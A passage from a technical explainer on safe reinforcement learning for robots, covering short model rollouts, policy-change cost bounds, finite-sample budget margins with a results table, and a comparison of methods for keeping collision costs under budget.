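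On Hopper, gradually lengthening the simulations from 1 step to 15 gave the best results, though keeping them at a single step preserved much of the benefit. Simulations of 200 steps did worse, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. The policy's predicted and real returns were highly correlated, and on the other tasks the model tended to predict less reward than the robot actually earned.

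Limiting the simulation improved performance in these experiments, but it does not always help. Lu and colleagues got their best Hopper scores with a heavy penalty and simulations of more than 40 steps. A short simulation also makes safety depend more on the cost critic. If a collision would come at step 40, a 15-step simulation ends before it, and only the critic can account for it.

Janner and colleagues' proof also bounds how much the real returns of two policies can differ. The same argument applies to cost. If the two policies' action probabilities never differ by more than $\epsilon$ in total variation distance, and no step costs more than 1, their expected costs differ by at most

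$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. If the starting policy has a cost of 20 and the budget is 25, the guarantee holds for $\epsilon$ up to 0.00025. It requires no model and no ensemble. But if rewards also lie between 0 and 1, the same bound limits the improvement in reward to 5, on a scale where the maximum is 100.

Methods used in practice allow much larger changes. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) train CPO and two other methods with a target of 0.01 for the KL divergence (a common measure of the difference between distributions) between successive policies. This permits a total variation distance of up to 0.07, about 280 times the limit in the example. Restricting updates this way may steady training, but it gives no useful guarantee about cost. Small steps also add up over hundreds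 of updates, so the designer has to collect new data during training.

### Tightening the budget for sampling error

Lim and Yoo also add a margin, but they base it on how much the measured costs vary rather than on disagreement between networks. They train with thousands of simulated robots at once, and each robot takes only ten steps between policy updates. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so almost no episode ends within one batch. They therefore start the robots at staggered points so the batch covers all 100 ten-step segments of an episode, then add up the segments' average costs.

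With $E$ simulated robots, let $S^2$ be the variance of the robots' separate cost estimates and $R$ their largest possible value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average estimate falls below its expected value by at most

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{E}}+\frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(E-1)} .$$

The training method then adds $b$ and an allowance $\varepsilon$ for distribution mismatch to the estimate, and uses the total as the cost. If the total is within the budget, then by the theorem the true cost is too, with probability $1-\delta$.

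For these tasks $R$ is 1,000, and $S^2$ is at most 24,375 when the average cost is 25. With $\delta = 0.05$, the margin $b$ is then at most 13.8 for 2,000 robots, 5.8 for 8,000 and 2.6 for 32,000. The measured effects follow this pattern. The table shows results for CPO on a navigation task with a cost limit of 25, averaged over eight seeds.

| Simulated robots | No margin: reward / cost | $b$ only: reward / cost | $b$ and $\varepsilon$: reward / cost |
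|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14.6 / 27.1 | 9.6 / 17.4 | 7.6 / 13.9 |
| 8,000 | 21.2 / 27.0 | 18.7 / 22.7 | 18.8 / 21.2 |
| 32,000 | 23.8 / 25.1 | 23.5 / 23.2 | 23.4 / 23.1 |

The full margin cut the reward by nearly half with 2,000 robots and by about 2% with 32,000. Adding robots helped more than lengthening segments, because the formula depends on the number of independent robots, not the number of steps. At 80,000 steps per update, the reward was 18.8 with 8,000 robots taking ten steps each and 16.4 with 2,000 robots taking 40 steps each.

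The allowance $\varepsilon$ is the weak point in the proof. A robot 990 steps into its episode got there under up to 99 earlier versions of the policy, so its state may differ from any that the current policy would reach. The theorem assumes that $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as the resulting error. Lim and Yoo estimate $\varepsilon$ with a neural network that predicts how much more often the current policy would reach each starting state, but they have no bound on that network's error. In the experiments, $\varepsilon$ alone made little difference to the cost. They note that tasks with a larger mismatch would be a better test.

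The bound also doesn't account for errors in a learned critic. When Lim and Yoo replaced the sampled costs with a critic's predictions, the cost still exceeded 25 in some settings, even with the full margin. For example, it was 26.9 with 8,000 robots on the same task.

The theorem applies to the policy that collected the batch, which the next update changes. It also allows a 5% chance of failure at each of 500 updates. Outside a simulator, collecting each batch of 20,000 steps would involve 500 unsafe steps, at a rate of 25 per 1,000.

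### What each method needs

| Method | Real violations | Simulator | Safe starting policy | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh trials | Yes, if the policy is unsafe | Can replace real trips | No | Later trips resemble the test |
| Logged evaluation | Those in the log | No | Yes, if the log comes from real trips | The policies overlap and the average is nearly Gaussian |
| Weighted conformal interval | Those in the held-out data | No | Yes, if the data come from real trips | Known ratio of visit frequencies |
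| Conformal policy control | Few, at the tolerated rate | No | Yes | Stable situations, stable choice of $\beta$ |
| Short simulations | Some, while collecting data | No, a learned model is enough | No | The model is accurate over a few steps |
| Small policy changes | Some, at the old policy's rate | No | Yes | The limit holds in every state |
| Finite-sample tightening | Hundreds per update on real robots | Yes, in practice | No | A limit on distribution mismatch |

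None of these methods needs known dynamics. A designer who already has a cautious policy, as SOOPER requires, can log its trips and compare candidates on them. Without such a policy or a good simulator, the designer can measure risk only by letting collisions happen.

The methods differ most when the data contain no collisions. Suppose the robot has made 300 clean trips, each with a possible cost of 0 or 1. The clean-run calculation gives an upper bound of 1% on the collision rate at 95% confidence. The formula for $b$ gives 2.9%, because its second term remains when the variance is 0. Conformal policy control includes an imaginary worst case, which adds 1/301, or 0.3%, to the estimated average risk if the policy is unchanged, and more as the policy moves away from the safe one. The Student-t bound is 0, and so is the margin from an ensemble whose members all predict no collisions.
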